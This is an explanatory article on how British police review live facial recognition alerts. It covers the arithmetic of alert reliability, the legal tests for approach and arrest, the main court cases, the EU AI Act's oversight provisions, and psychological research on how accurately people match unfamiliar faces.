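# Human oversight of facial recognition alerts: the officer's decision and how to check it

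## What happens between a facial recognition alert and a police stop?

Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares the faces of people passing a camera with images of people the police are looking for, in real time. British forces run it from marked vans, lampposts and camera masts. At least 13 forces had used it by December 2025, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). When the software finds a close resemblance, it raises an alert, and a trained officer compares the two faces and decides whether to approach the person. According to the guide, this check makes a wrongful arrest far less likely. How much protection it gives depends partly on the officer's skill and partly on the share of alerts that are correct, because the officer's task is very different when nearly every alert is right than when most are wrong.

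The vocabulary comes from the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales. Others have adopted it, including the Home Office, whose *IE Facial Recognition Policy* for immigration enforcement has definitions in line with the College's. Some of the terms sound alike but are used to count quite different events, so it helps to define them early.

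### From the camera to the alert

Before each deployment, officers compile a watchlist, a set of images of the people they are looking for. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) gives the usual size as several hundred to a few thousand entries. Most of the images are custody photographs. The software turns each one into a biometric template, a numerical description of the face's features. Templates work only with the algorithm that made them, so a force that changes its algorithm must regenerate them all from the original images.

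Suppose a woman walks down a shopping street towards the camera. She enters the zone of recognition, the part of the camera's field of view where it can capture a face well enough for comparison. A typical two-megapixel camera can cover three or four people side by side, and current systems need 20 to 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes. If she looks down at the wrong moment, or a taller person walks in front of her, the software may never get a usable picture.

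If it does get one, the remaining steps are automatic. The software detects her face in the video, extracts its features into a template and compares that template with those on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a higher score means a closer resemblance. A score above a set threshold triggers an alert. Dorset Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.64. If none of the woman's scores passes it, the software deletes her template immediately.

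A score of 0.64 measures how closely two pictures resemble each other on the algorithm's own scale. It does not mean there is a 64% chance that they show the same person. Dorset Police at one point call the number a "confidence score", which could mislead an officer who has to interpret it quickly.

The police choose the threshold. Lowering it makes the software flag more possible matches, including more people who merely look like someone on the list. Raising it reduces these wrong alerts but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed, an error the College calls a false negative, or missed alert. Officers can dismiss a wrong alert, but they can't correct a missed one because they receive no alert for a wanted person who scores below the threshold.

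### From the alert to the approach

Suppose one of the woman's scores passes the threshold. The system displays the probe image, which is her face from the video, and the candidate image, which is the watchlist photograph it resembles. In Dorset the reviewer also sees the score. British Transport Police add information about why the person on the watchlist is of interest.

The LFR operator, the officer or staff member who runs the system, normally assesses the alert first. The College calls the human assessment of an alert "adjudication" and asks the people doing it to consider what might have caused a false match. The cause may lie in the person (a head covering, a cigarette, a downward glance), the system (such as the algorithm) or the surroundings (such as glare, rain or dim light). The operator then passes the alert to an LFR engagement officer on the street, who makes the final decision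 and may well choose not to stop the person.

The work is split this way because an operator should not make a decision that another officer merely carries out, according to a footnote in the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026). The officer who approaches the woman has to form an independent view and understand the legal basis for any action that follows.

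Written procedures do not always keep this division clear. British Transport Police give the final decision to the engagement officer in their role descriptions, but in their summary of the process, either the operator or the engagement officer reviews the alert and decides whether to engage. Dorset Police use the same "either" wording. Under that wording, one person's review might be enough. The Home Office has a longer chain for its deployments at ports. A police officer reviews the images and refers an apparent match to an immigration officer, who reviews it again and, if satisfied, sends a description of the passenger to a second immigration officer, who approaches the passenger. A description is enough to find someone in a crowd, but without the images the second immigration officer cannot check the comparison.

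All of this happens while the woman is walking away. British Transport Police track recognition time, which has to be short enough for officers to respond before the person has gone too far. They add that the real delay is always longer, because the operator needs time to assess the alert and the engagement officer needs time to decide.

If the officer approaches her, the College calls this an engagement. It may be just a conversation, and it may or may not involve a legal power. The officer tries to establish who she is and afterwards tells the operator what happened. The Home Office expects the operator to log every alert, including those that lead to no further action, along with the operator's own assessment, the decision whether to engage and the outcome of any engagement.

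### Two kinds of wrong alert

The College classifies alerts by whether they were correct and whether an officer engaged the person to check. An alert is a true alert if the reviewer concludes from the images that they show the same person, and a *confirmed* true alert once an officer has engaged the person and established that the identity matches. It is a false alert if the operator judges it wrong from the images alone, and a *confirmed* false alert if an officer finds it wrong after engaging the person.

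False alerts and confirmed false alerts mean nearly opposite things for human oversight. A false alert is a software error that a person caught, and the woman it flagged never knew about it. When a person lets the error through, it becomes a confirmed false alert, and an officer approaches someone who is not on the watchlist.

False alerts and confirmed false alerts also differ as evidence. A false alert records only the operator's opinion about two photographs. If the operator wrongly dismisses a genuine match, it will be logged as a false alert, the wanted person will not be stopped, and probably nobody will discover the mistake. A confirmed false alert rests on an identity check, which the police can make only by approaching the wrong person.

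The true recognition rate, one of two rates that summarise the system's accuracy, is the proportion of times the system correctly produces an alert when someone on the watchlist walks past. Forces cannot measure it on the people they are looking for, because nobody knows how many of them walked by undetected. Instead, forces put officers and staff on a test list called a "Blue Watchlist", have them walk through the zone of recognition, and count how often the system detects them.

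The false alert rate is the share of people passing the camera who wrongly trigger an alert. The College counts false alerts and confirmed false alerts together. British Transport Police and Dorset Police calculate the rate twice, once for all the software's alerts (the system rate) and once for those left after the operator has dismissed the ones that look wrong (the operational rate). If 10,000 people pass, the software raises 10 false alerts and the operator dismisses seven, the system rate is 0.1% and the operational rate is 0.03%. The difference shows how much the operator reduced the false alert rate, provided that the dismissed alerts were wrong.

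A third figure, the false match rate, is the share of *comparisons* between different people that the software wrongly scores above the threshold. The software compares each passer-by with every image on the watchlist, so with 1,000 images, a false match rate of one in a million means roughly a one in a thousand chance of a wrong alert for each person who walks past. This causes some confusion, because the first number makes the same system sound much more accurate. Longer watchlists produce more wrong alerts, which is a good reason to keep them short, as British Transport Police tell their officers to do.

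### How likely is it that an alert is right?

The College illustrates its two rates with round numbers. If 10 people on the watchlist pass the camera and nine trigger a correct alert, the true recognition rate is 90%. If one person in every 1,000 who pass triggers an alert without being on the watchlist, the false alert rate is 0.1%. The engagement officer needs a different number, the probability that a given alert is correct.

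Suppose a crowd of 10,000 includes 10 people on the watchlist. The software correctly flags nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the crowd, which is 10 people. Officers therefore receive 19 alerts, of which nine, or about 47%, are right. An officer who took the 0.1% rate to mean that each alert was 99.9% certain would be badly mistaken, even though the rate is accurate.

If the false alert rate is 0.001% and everything else stays the same, the expected number of wrong alerts drops to 0.1, or one for every ten crowds of this size. With nine correct alerts, about 99% of alerts would then be correct. The table also includes a crowd in which only one person is on the watchlist.

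| Watchlisted people among 10,000 | False alert rate | Expected correct alerts | Expected wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

The general rule is short. Let *p* be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *T* the true recognition rate and *F* the false alert rate. The chance that an alert is right is then

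*pT* / (*pT* + *F*).

An alert is more likely right than wrong only if *F* is smaller than *pT*. Wanted people are rare in any ordinary crowd, so *p* is tiny and *F* must be even smaller. The same software at the same threshold can therefore be reliable outside a venue where several wanted people are likely to appear, but unreliable on a street where hardly any are.

The 0.1% in this example is the highest false alert rate that Dorset Police accept, and the Home Office procedure sets the same limit. A deployment could stay within that limit and still send officers more wrong alerts than right ones. Actual performance appears to be much better. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the Metropolitan Police's count as 10 people falsely flagged in a year that produced 962 arrests. But the limit is what forces have committed to in writing, and it would be a weak guarantee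 if the software, the crowd or the threshold changed.

The same arithmetic shows the effect of raising the threshold. In an invented example, a force raises its threshold, and the true recognition rate falls from 90% to 80% while the false alert rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. The real changes depend on the algorithm. In the crowd with 10 watchlisted people, there are now eight correct alerts and one wrong one, so 89% are right. Nine fewer people are wrongly flagged, but one more wanted person is missed. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the wanted person might do next, which the software cannot determine.

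A figure such as 47% or 89% is an average over all the alerts at a deployment, while the officer has to judge a single alert. The average is the right place to start, because an officer who doesn't know whether the system is usually right or usually wrong will have trouble deciding how hard to look. Comparing the two faces should then move the officer's estimate up or down, and a sharp, well-lit picture with a score far above the threshold deserves more trust than a blurred one that barely cleared it. Forces could estimate this average from their own logs. Dorset Police mention false alerts as a proportion of all alerts as a "potential measure of efficacy", and one minus that proportion is close to the number the officer needs.

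### Searches that a person starts

Police use facial recognition in two other ways, and in both a person acts before the software runs. In a retrospective search, investigators take a still image of an unknown person, for instance from a doorbell camera, and search it against stored faces. All forces in England and Wales do this, using the custody photographs on the Police National Database. The system returns a list of the most similar images, a trained operator decides whether any of them is a match, and an investigating officer makes further checks. Police have more time than they do on the street, but the list of similar faces may not include the right one, and the person in the picture is not there to answer questions.

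In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name and runs the picture through a phone app. South Wales Police and Gwent Police use it, and the Metropolitan Police have announced a six-month trial for a small number of trained users in frontline and custody roles.

The College of Policing regards such searches as fundamentally different from live use because a person has chosen to submit that particular image, so somebody already had a reason to ask who it showed. A live camera scans everyone in view, and no officer had any reason to notice the woman on the shopping street until the alert appeared.

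## What does the officer have to decide, and what does the law require?

When police say that a human decides what to do about an alert, they mean three decisions. An officer judges whether the two pictures show the same person, whether to approach that person, and whether the law allows anything more than a conversation. *Government Response to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee’s letter*, the UK government's 2024 reply to a House of Lords committee, sets out the same order, in which the officer decides whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage, and "only then what action, if any, to take".

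An officer can get one of these right and another wrong. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching civil orders or notification requirements, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A correct identification would not by itself have justified arresting any of the other 79.

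### Do the pictures show the same person?

Most of the evidence for this decision is in the two images, but how often alerts at that deployment have been right also matters. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on the Metropolitan Police's policy, Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe the task as deciding whether the match is "viable". That word is loose enough that one officer may take it to mean "I think this is her" and another "I can't rule her out", and the second officer will approach many more strangers.

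Comparing the faces more closely will not catch every error. In 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson after an alert matched him with his brother, and a careful reviewer could easily have agreed with the match. A reviewer can judge whether two faces look alike, but establishing who someone is usually takes a name, a document or a fingerprint.

No statute in England and Wales specifies how sure the officer must be. The Met's policy requires officers to consider the possible causes of a false match and leaves the rest to their judgement. To exercise real judgement, an officer needs both images at a usable size, enough time to compare them, some demonstrated skill at matching unfamiliar faces, and permission to conclude that the software is wrong.

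### Should an officer approach?

Police officers need no special power to speak to someone in the street, but the woman in the earlier example has no general duty to reply. The High Court settled the question of duty in *Rice v Connolly* (1966), when it held that a man who refused to give police his full name and address had not obstructed them.

Under the Met's policy, the senior officers who authorise deployments must assume that approaching someone after an alert always engages that person's right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. So the police need a proportionate reason to approach her, even though they don't need a power of arrest.

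That reason depends partly on the match and partly on why the person is on the watchlist. The Met can list people it suspects of offences and people the courts want. It can also list missing people and victims of serious crime where intelligence suggests they are nearby. A doubtful resemblance might justify a quiet question to someone who could be a missing teenager. If the listed person is thought to carry a knife, the officer has to weigh the danger of letting that person pass against the danger of confronting a stranger as though he were armed.

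The Met's policy contains two instructions that are hard to reconcile. It states that "It must not be an automatic consequence that an Alert results in an Engagement", but it also sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage, subject to their adjudication of the alert and an assessment of risk. The most likely reading is that an officer who accepts the match will normally engage, while one who doubts it may choose not to. On that reading, engaging is barely a separate decision, because it normally follows from the officer's comparison of the faces.

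Whether officers are free to disregard an alert in practice depends on things the policy can't control, such as how a supervisor reacts when an officer lets someone pass who later turns out to have been wanted. Missing a suspect can embarrass the officer, while an unnecessary stop mostly harms the person stopped. Officers who have to explain why they didn't approach someone, but never why they did, will probably approach people too often.

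### Is there a power to detain, search or arrest?

Once the woman is no longer free to leave, the officer needs a legal power, and most such powers depend on reasonable suspicion. Section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows an officer to arrest someone without a warrant if the officer has reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an offence and to believe the arrest is necessary, for example to establish the person's name. Section 1 allows an officer to stop and search someone if the officer has reasonable grounds to suspect that the search will turn up stolen goods or items such as weapons.

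Code A, the official code of practice on stop and search, splits reasonable suspicion into two parts. The officer must genuinely suspect, and the suspicion must have an objective basis in facts, information or intelligence. The suspicion must also be the officer's own. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), the House of Lords held that an arresting officer may rely on what colleagues said at a briefing, but that an order to make the arrest is not enough. By the same reasoning, an officer may take an alert into account but must still form their own suspicion.

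The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued in 2025 that an alert alone is not reasonable suspicion. If they are right, a person whom officers approach only because of an alert may decline to answer and walk away. Code A supports their argument because it gives officers no power to detain someone to find grounds for a search, and officers cannot treat a refusal to answer as grounds.

On the other side, there is a respectable argument that an alert from an accurate system should count for no less than an entry in a police database. Suspicion can fall well short of proof, and in *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire Constabulary* (2001), the Court of Appeal accepted that an entry on the Police National Computer could give an officer reasonable grounds for an arrest.

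To arrest the woman as a suspect, an officer has to believe that there are grounds to suspect the person on the watchlist of an offence, and that the woman is probably, or at least plausibly, that person. The watchlist record may well provide the grounds for suspecting an offence, since the Met's rules require reasonable grounds before it lists someone as a suspect. The alert is evidence only of identity, and its strength varies widely. In the worked example earlier, the share of alerts that were right ranged from 8% to 99%.

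Yeung and Li's conclusion is therefore strongest when the officer knows only that the system raised an alert. If the officer has compared two good images, read the record and noticed that the woman's height and age also fit, a court might accept a suspicion formed in this way. The woman could then still refuse to answer, but refusing would not necessarily end the encounter.

Other entries on the watchlist call for different evidence. If a court has issued a warrant for someone's arrest, the officer needs no fresh suspicion of an offence and mainly has to confirm the person's identity. If the person is subject to a court order, the officer also needs some reason to think they have broken it. At ports, Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000 lets officers question people without suspicion and makes it an offence to refuse to answer. The Met's policy allows people sought for such questioning to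 be included on some watchlists, but only where the law permits the examination. The officer therefore has to know which kind of entry produced the alert before deciding which powers apply.

The Met's policy is close to Yeung and Li's position. Under the policy, an alert alone should not count as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, and officers should make further enquiries first. There is an exception when a person does not comply and the officer honestly believes that an arrest or detention cannot wait for further checks. The officer should then make those checks as soon as they reasonably can. But an honest belief satisfies only half of the legal test. The officer also needs reasonable grounds at the moment of arrest, and must be able to say what they were.

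### What have the courts said about the human check?

The first major case in Britain was *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the force's use of LFR in the city. In 2019 the Divisional Court, a panel of the High Court, rejected his claim. He had argued, among other things, that the force had not properly considered whether its software might be biased by race or sex. In response, the court gave weight to a human "failsafe": no officer would act against a member of the public until the operator had reviewed the images and personally concluded that they matched.

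In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that this was not enough. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when they make decisions. The court treated this as a duty about process, which a body can breach even if nobody proves a discriminatory result. Panopticon's *AI and Policing* explains that the force breached the duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. A human check might reduce the harm done by biased software, but the force still had to take those steps. The judges also pointed out that people make mistakes, particularly when they identify others, as the criminal courts have long recognised.

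The court's reasoning could also apply to the officers who review alerts. Since 2020, the National Physical Laboratory has tested the algorithm that the Met and South Wales Police used and reported no statistically significant differences by race or gender at the settings the forces use. Because this tested only the software, it would not show whether officers are more likely to accept a wrong match for some groups than for others.

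Bridges also won because the force's policies left too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras. He lost on proportionality because the Court of Appeal considered the effect on him negligible. But he was not on the watchlist and no officer had stopped him, so the ruling offers little guidance on how serious it is to stop the wrong person.

In *Thompson and Carlo*, Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's September 2024 policy gave officers too much discretion over where to use LFR. They did not claim that LFR was unlawful in principle. Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They found that the policy's rules on a deployment's purpose, location and watchlist worked together to prevent arbitrary decisions, and that senior officers also had to judge each deployment proportionate.

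The judges quoted the policy's rules on adjudication and said they make clear that an alert should not lead automatically to a stop or an arrest. But their reasons for upholding the policy were mainly about how police choose places and watchlists. They did not examine whether officers review alerts well, and they did not need to decide whether an alert can create reasonable suspicion.

They left a good deal else undecided:

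- **Necessity and proportionality.** The claimants raised neither, so the judgment does not establish that any particular deployment was justified.
- **Equality.** The claimants did not rely on the equality duty, and the judges described the submissions on racial discrimination as thin. The Court of Appeal's remarks in *Bridges* about the human check therefore stand.
- **Thompson's own stop.** It happened under an earlier policy. He withdrew that part of the claim under an agreement that included a payment from the Met, and the court did not rule on whether officers had treated him lawfully.
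- **The use of watchlists.** The Met's lists contained roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names, and some were identical in size, which suggested that the force had reused them. The judges said this concerned how the Met applied its policy, which was outside the claim.
- **Fixed cameras.** William Page, a legal academic writing for Inforrm, notes that the court dismissed questions about permanent camera networks as speculation.

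Thompson said he intended to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money to support him. In late October 2026, Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* still gave the April dismissal as the outcome and mentioned no appeal. It is unclear whether he applied for permission to appeal and, if he did, what the result was.

### When does UK data protection law count a decision as human?

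The Lords committee had asked the Home Office to collect feedback from LFR operators and report on it publicly, to make sure that the human decision was meaningful. The UK government saw no need to ensure this in practice. It reasoned that algorithms only suggest possible matches and that only police officers can speak to people or arrest them. It added that the Data Protection Act 2018 already covered human decision-making. The committee wanted to know whether the person exercised any judgement about the alert, and this reasoning shows only that a person carries out the stop.

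The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the law more explicit by replacing the rules on automated decisions by police with new sections 50A to 50D of the 2018 Act, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The stricter rules apply to "significant" decisions, which are those that have an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly serious adverse effect. An arrest is plainly significant, but a short, voluntary conversation might not be.

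LFR also uses biometric data, which the Act treats as sensitive. Police may not take a significant decision based on such data by solely automated means unless the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision. If an officer detained the woman because a phone buzzed, without looking at either picture, it would be hard to call the officer's involvement meaningful. The force would then need a law that allowed it to take the decision automatically.

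The Act does not define "meaningful" much further. Anyone assessing the human's involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The Act sets no minimum review time or test of competence. If a case came to court, a log showing that the reviewer sometimes rejected alerts, and why, would be useful evidence for the force. If the reviewer had accepted every alert within a second, the log would instead help the person who had been detained.

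Where solely automated decisions are lawful, the person affected normally has a right to learn about the decision, make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Police can withhold these safeguards when necessary, for instance to avoid harming an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as is reasonably practicable, which may be after the person has been detained.

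### What does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act sets more specific duties, though it does not bind British police. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, including searching for certain victims and missing people, preventing serious threats such as terrorist attacks, and searching for suspects in listed serious crimes. Police may use it for these purposes only if their member state's own law permits it. Under Article 5(3), a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and nobody may rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person.

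Article 5(3) therefore covers an arrest, but it may not cover an approach that has no legal consequences. The word "solely" is also open to argument, because an officer who glances at two photographs and agrees with the software has technically added something to the output.

Article 14(4) requires providers to supply each high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. The requirement mainly concerns design and information. An on-screen warning might help a provider comply, but it would not prove that officers had become less inclined to agree with the machine.

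Article 14(5) adds a requirement for systems that identify people at a distance. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm an identification before an organisation takes any action or decision based on it. "Any action" is broader than "adverse legal effect", so it seems to include walking up to someone. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, allow the person operating the system to be one of the two. A British operator and engagement officer could therefore meet a similar rule if each compared the images independently, but not if the officer followed the operator's instruction without doing so.

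However, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A national legislature could therefore exempt street policing, where a second review is hardest to fit in and a mistaken identification can lead to an arrest. Whether two reviewers catch more errors than one is a separate, empirical question.

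Under Article 26(10), police who use the system retrospectively in a criminal investigation to look for a suspect or convicted person must obtain approval from a judicial or administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours of using it. They don't need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The article also prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime and repeats the ban on adverse legal decisions based solely on the system's output.

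These provisions do not all apply yet. Article 5(3) has applied since 2 February 2025, so police in the EU may not arrest someone solely because a live system identified them. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to facial recognition from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Act does not require two people to check the match or the provider to design against automation bias. Retrospective searches are already subject to Article 11 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

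### What would the promised UK law change?

The UK government intends to replace what it calls a patchwork of laws with a dedicated legal framework. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* reported that the King's Speech of May 2026 placed the framework in a planned Police Reform Bill. On 4 November the government responded to its public consultation in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), which promises "specific powers and obligations" for those who use the technology and an independent oversight body to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

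The accompanying Home Office announcement gives some details. Police could use facial recognition only when they believed that wanted people could be in an area. Independent testers would check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. The new body could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, and ministers would consult it when writing a statutory code of practice. The announcement sets out no duty for the officer who reviews an alert. The only reference to that officer comes from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who welcomes the plans because "a real police officer" will make the final decision.

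In his response to the consultation, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said the framework must guard against policing becoming "the automated execution of algorithmic outputs", The Stack reported. After the government published its plans, he listed questions for it to answer before it introduced the bill in Parliament, including which safeguards would be in the Act and which would be left to the code, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. So in mid-November 2026 there was still no bill before Parliament.

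That choice matters for the human reviewer. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached". How far that is true will depend on the new body's powers and the Act's wording. The Met's rule that an alert alone is not sufficient grounds for an arrest is currently force policy, which the Met can rewrite. If Parliament put the same rule in the Act, every force would have to follow it, and a person arrested because of an alert could rely on it directly in court.

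## How well can people spot a false match?

A human check on an alert only helps if the reviewer can tell when the software is wrong. Psychologists have studied this skill by asking people whether photographs of strangers show the same person. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) reports that the average observer gets 10% to 30% of these judgements wrong, depending on the test. Some people are almost always right, while others do barely better than guessing.

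### Why strangers are hard to compare

Most people can recognise a friend in a poor photograph because they have seen that face in many lights and moods and from many angles. An officer comparing two pictures of a woman he has never met lacks that experience, so he has to guess how much her face might change with age, weight, make-up or a different camera.

In *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations*, Andrews and Burton (2013) asked people to sort photographs of two strangers by identity. Participants who didn't know how many people the pictures showed made 7.5 piles on average. *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* (2025) describes a similar 2011 finding by Jenkins and colleagues. British participants mistook photographs of one Dutch celebrity for several people, while Dutch participants who knew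 the celebrities sorted them perfectly.

People are better at matching faces they know, even when the images are poor. *More than a sum of parts* describes a study in which people matched photographs to low-quality CCTV pictures. Participants who knew the people shown were right about 90% of the time, and those who didn't were significantly less accurate with the same images. Police reviewers nearly always have to match faces they don't know.

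### How passport officers compared with students

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a task that Australian passport officers do every day. When someone applies for a passport, software searches existing passport photographs for the same face under another name, a possible sign of fraud. It lists the closest matches, and an officer decides whether the applicant is among them.

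The researchers built these lists from real passport photographs. For each applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was not in the list.

In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They were right on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. A student who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% but missed every fraudulent application.

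The second experiment compared 24 passport officers with 48 untrained people. Everyone had 18 seconds per list. The officers were right 48.1% of the time and the untrained group 47.6%. The officers averaged eight years in the job, but those with longer service were no more accurate. Scores among passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so a reviewer's ability mattered far more than their experience.

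These error rates are much higher than the 30% that Bruce and colleagues found in 1999, when people looked for a face among ten photographs taken minutes apart. Part of the reason is that the two pictures of each adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average. White and colleagues also attribute the higher rates partly to the software, which had searched an enormous database for look-alikes. People mistook these for the applicant more easily than the faces researchers had chosen by hand in earlier studies.

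The task resembles a retrospective search. Reviewing a live alert is simpler, because the reviewer compares one passer-by with one watchlist image, so the 50% error rate may not apply to live alerts. The finding about experience is more worrying for police, because it suggests that practice alone won't make officers good at this.

In earlier experiments, people made more errors with faces of an ethnicity other than their own. In an unplanned analysis, White and colleagues instead found that accuracy was 52% for applicants who were not white and 48% for those who were. They suggest that the software found closer look-alikes for white applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white. If that is right, the make-up of a database can affect how often reviewers make mistakes about different groups.

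### Do specialists do better?

White and colleagues also tested seven facial examiners, specialists who compare images in suspected fraud cases. The examiners were right 69.1% of the time, about 21 percentage points more than the other groups. They chose the wrong face less often, but missed the applicant's face just as often as the other groups did. The sample was small, and the study could not establish whether the examiners' advantage came from training, mentoring or natural talent.

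Other people, whom psychologists call super-recognisers, are exceptionally good with faces without special training. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) compared them with examiners on 20 difficult pairs from an international test for forensic laboratories. They measured accuracy as the chance that someone would give a higher "same person" rating to a true match than to a false one, so guessing would score 50%. Examiners scored 91% and super-recognisers 88%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Novices, most of them Metropolitan Police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces, scored 76%.

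The examiners spent an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, and the super-recognisers 1.1 hours. An officer can't work that slowly while the person is walking away from the camera. In a separate test described in the same study, examiners did no better than students when they saw each pair for only two seconds, but did better when they had 30 seconds.

Super-recognisers keep most of their advantage when working quickly. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023) found that 38 Australian police super-recognisers scored 88% after two seconds and 94% after 30 seconds, on the same measure of accuracy. They therefore seem well suited to live alerts, and Towler and colleagues recommend them for urgent work such as surveillance.

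But super-recognisers tend to say "same person", which is the wrong tendency for catching false matches. Nearly a third of their errors on the forensic test were highly confident claims that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no errors of this kind and answered "inconclusive" 9% of the time, compared with 0.3% for super-recognisers. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, also found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident end of the scale.

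Towler and colleagues argue that further investigation can often correct these mistakes quickly. But for a live alert, further investigation usually means stopping the person, which the reviewer is supposed to prevent when the match is false.

### What happens when the software is stricter?

Police can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but this also changes which false matches the reviewer sees. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with 801 untrained volunteers and four commercial algorithms.

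The researchers started with about 2,300 good-quality, passport-style photographs and excluded twins. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million comparisons between different people would produce a false match. They used these thresholds to sort false matches into three bands, from those that would pass only a loose threshold to those that would pass a strict one.

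The researchers took the three highest-scoring false matches from each band. For each algorithm, they added the three lowest-scoring true matches that still passed the strictest threshold. Each volunteer saw the 12 pairs for one algorithm in random order and rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that it showed different people to certain that it showed the same person. The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection. Volunteers had no time limit and did not know what the algorithm had decided.

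The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest. They also rejected a third of the true matches. The table gives the results for each band and two measures that separate a reviewer's skill from their tendency to say yes or no. The acceptance rate for the middle band is calculated from the two published measures.

| False match rate at the edges of the band | False matches wrongly accepted | Sensitivity (*d'*) | Criterion (*c*) |
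|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Sensitivity, written *d'* and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well someone can tell true matches from false ones. A reviewer who accepts both equally often has a *d'* of zero, however many they accept. The criterion, *c*, measures which answer the reviewer favors. It is positive if they tend to say "different people" and negative if they tend to say "same person".

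Both come from the share of true matches that the reviewer accepts, *H*, and the share of false matches that they accept, *F*. The formulas use *z*, which converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve:

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

In the loosest band, *H* is 67% and *F* is 8.5%, which convert to about 0.44 and −1.37. The gap between them is 1.81, and half their sum with the sign reversed is about 0.46. Separating these two measures is useful because an officer who starts saying "different" more often will catch more false matches and turn away more true ones, without getting any better at comparing faces.

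The drop in *d'* in the strictest band means that these false matches were harder to tell from true ones. The drop in *c* follows from the calculation, which uses the same 67% for true matches in every band, so *c* has to fall when people accept more false matches. Edakoth and colleagues describe it as reviewers being less inclined to say "different people", but the volunteers couldn't have set a different standard for each band, because they saw the pairs in random order and didn't know which band each came from.

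In Edakoth and colleagues' figures, detection of false matches fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest setting, and wrong acceptances more than doubled. The paper misstates this at one point, saying that detection "dropped by more than half".

### Were some algorithms' mistakes harder to catch?

The volunteers' performance also varied between algorithms, even though the four algorithms were about equally accurate. Going by the published measures, people accepted about 16% of one algorithm's false matches in the strictest band and 29% of another's. Officers could therefore make quite different numbers of mistakes with two products that have similar accuracy scores, which a force might want to know before buying one.

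This result needs confirming with many more faces. About 200 people reviewed each algorithm's false matches, but they all saw the same three pairs in each band, so the result may only reflect one algorithm producing a convincing pair of look-alikes. The finding that volunteers rejected a third of true matches also rests on few images, because the four sets of pairs overlapped and contained only six different true matches in total.

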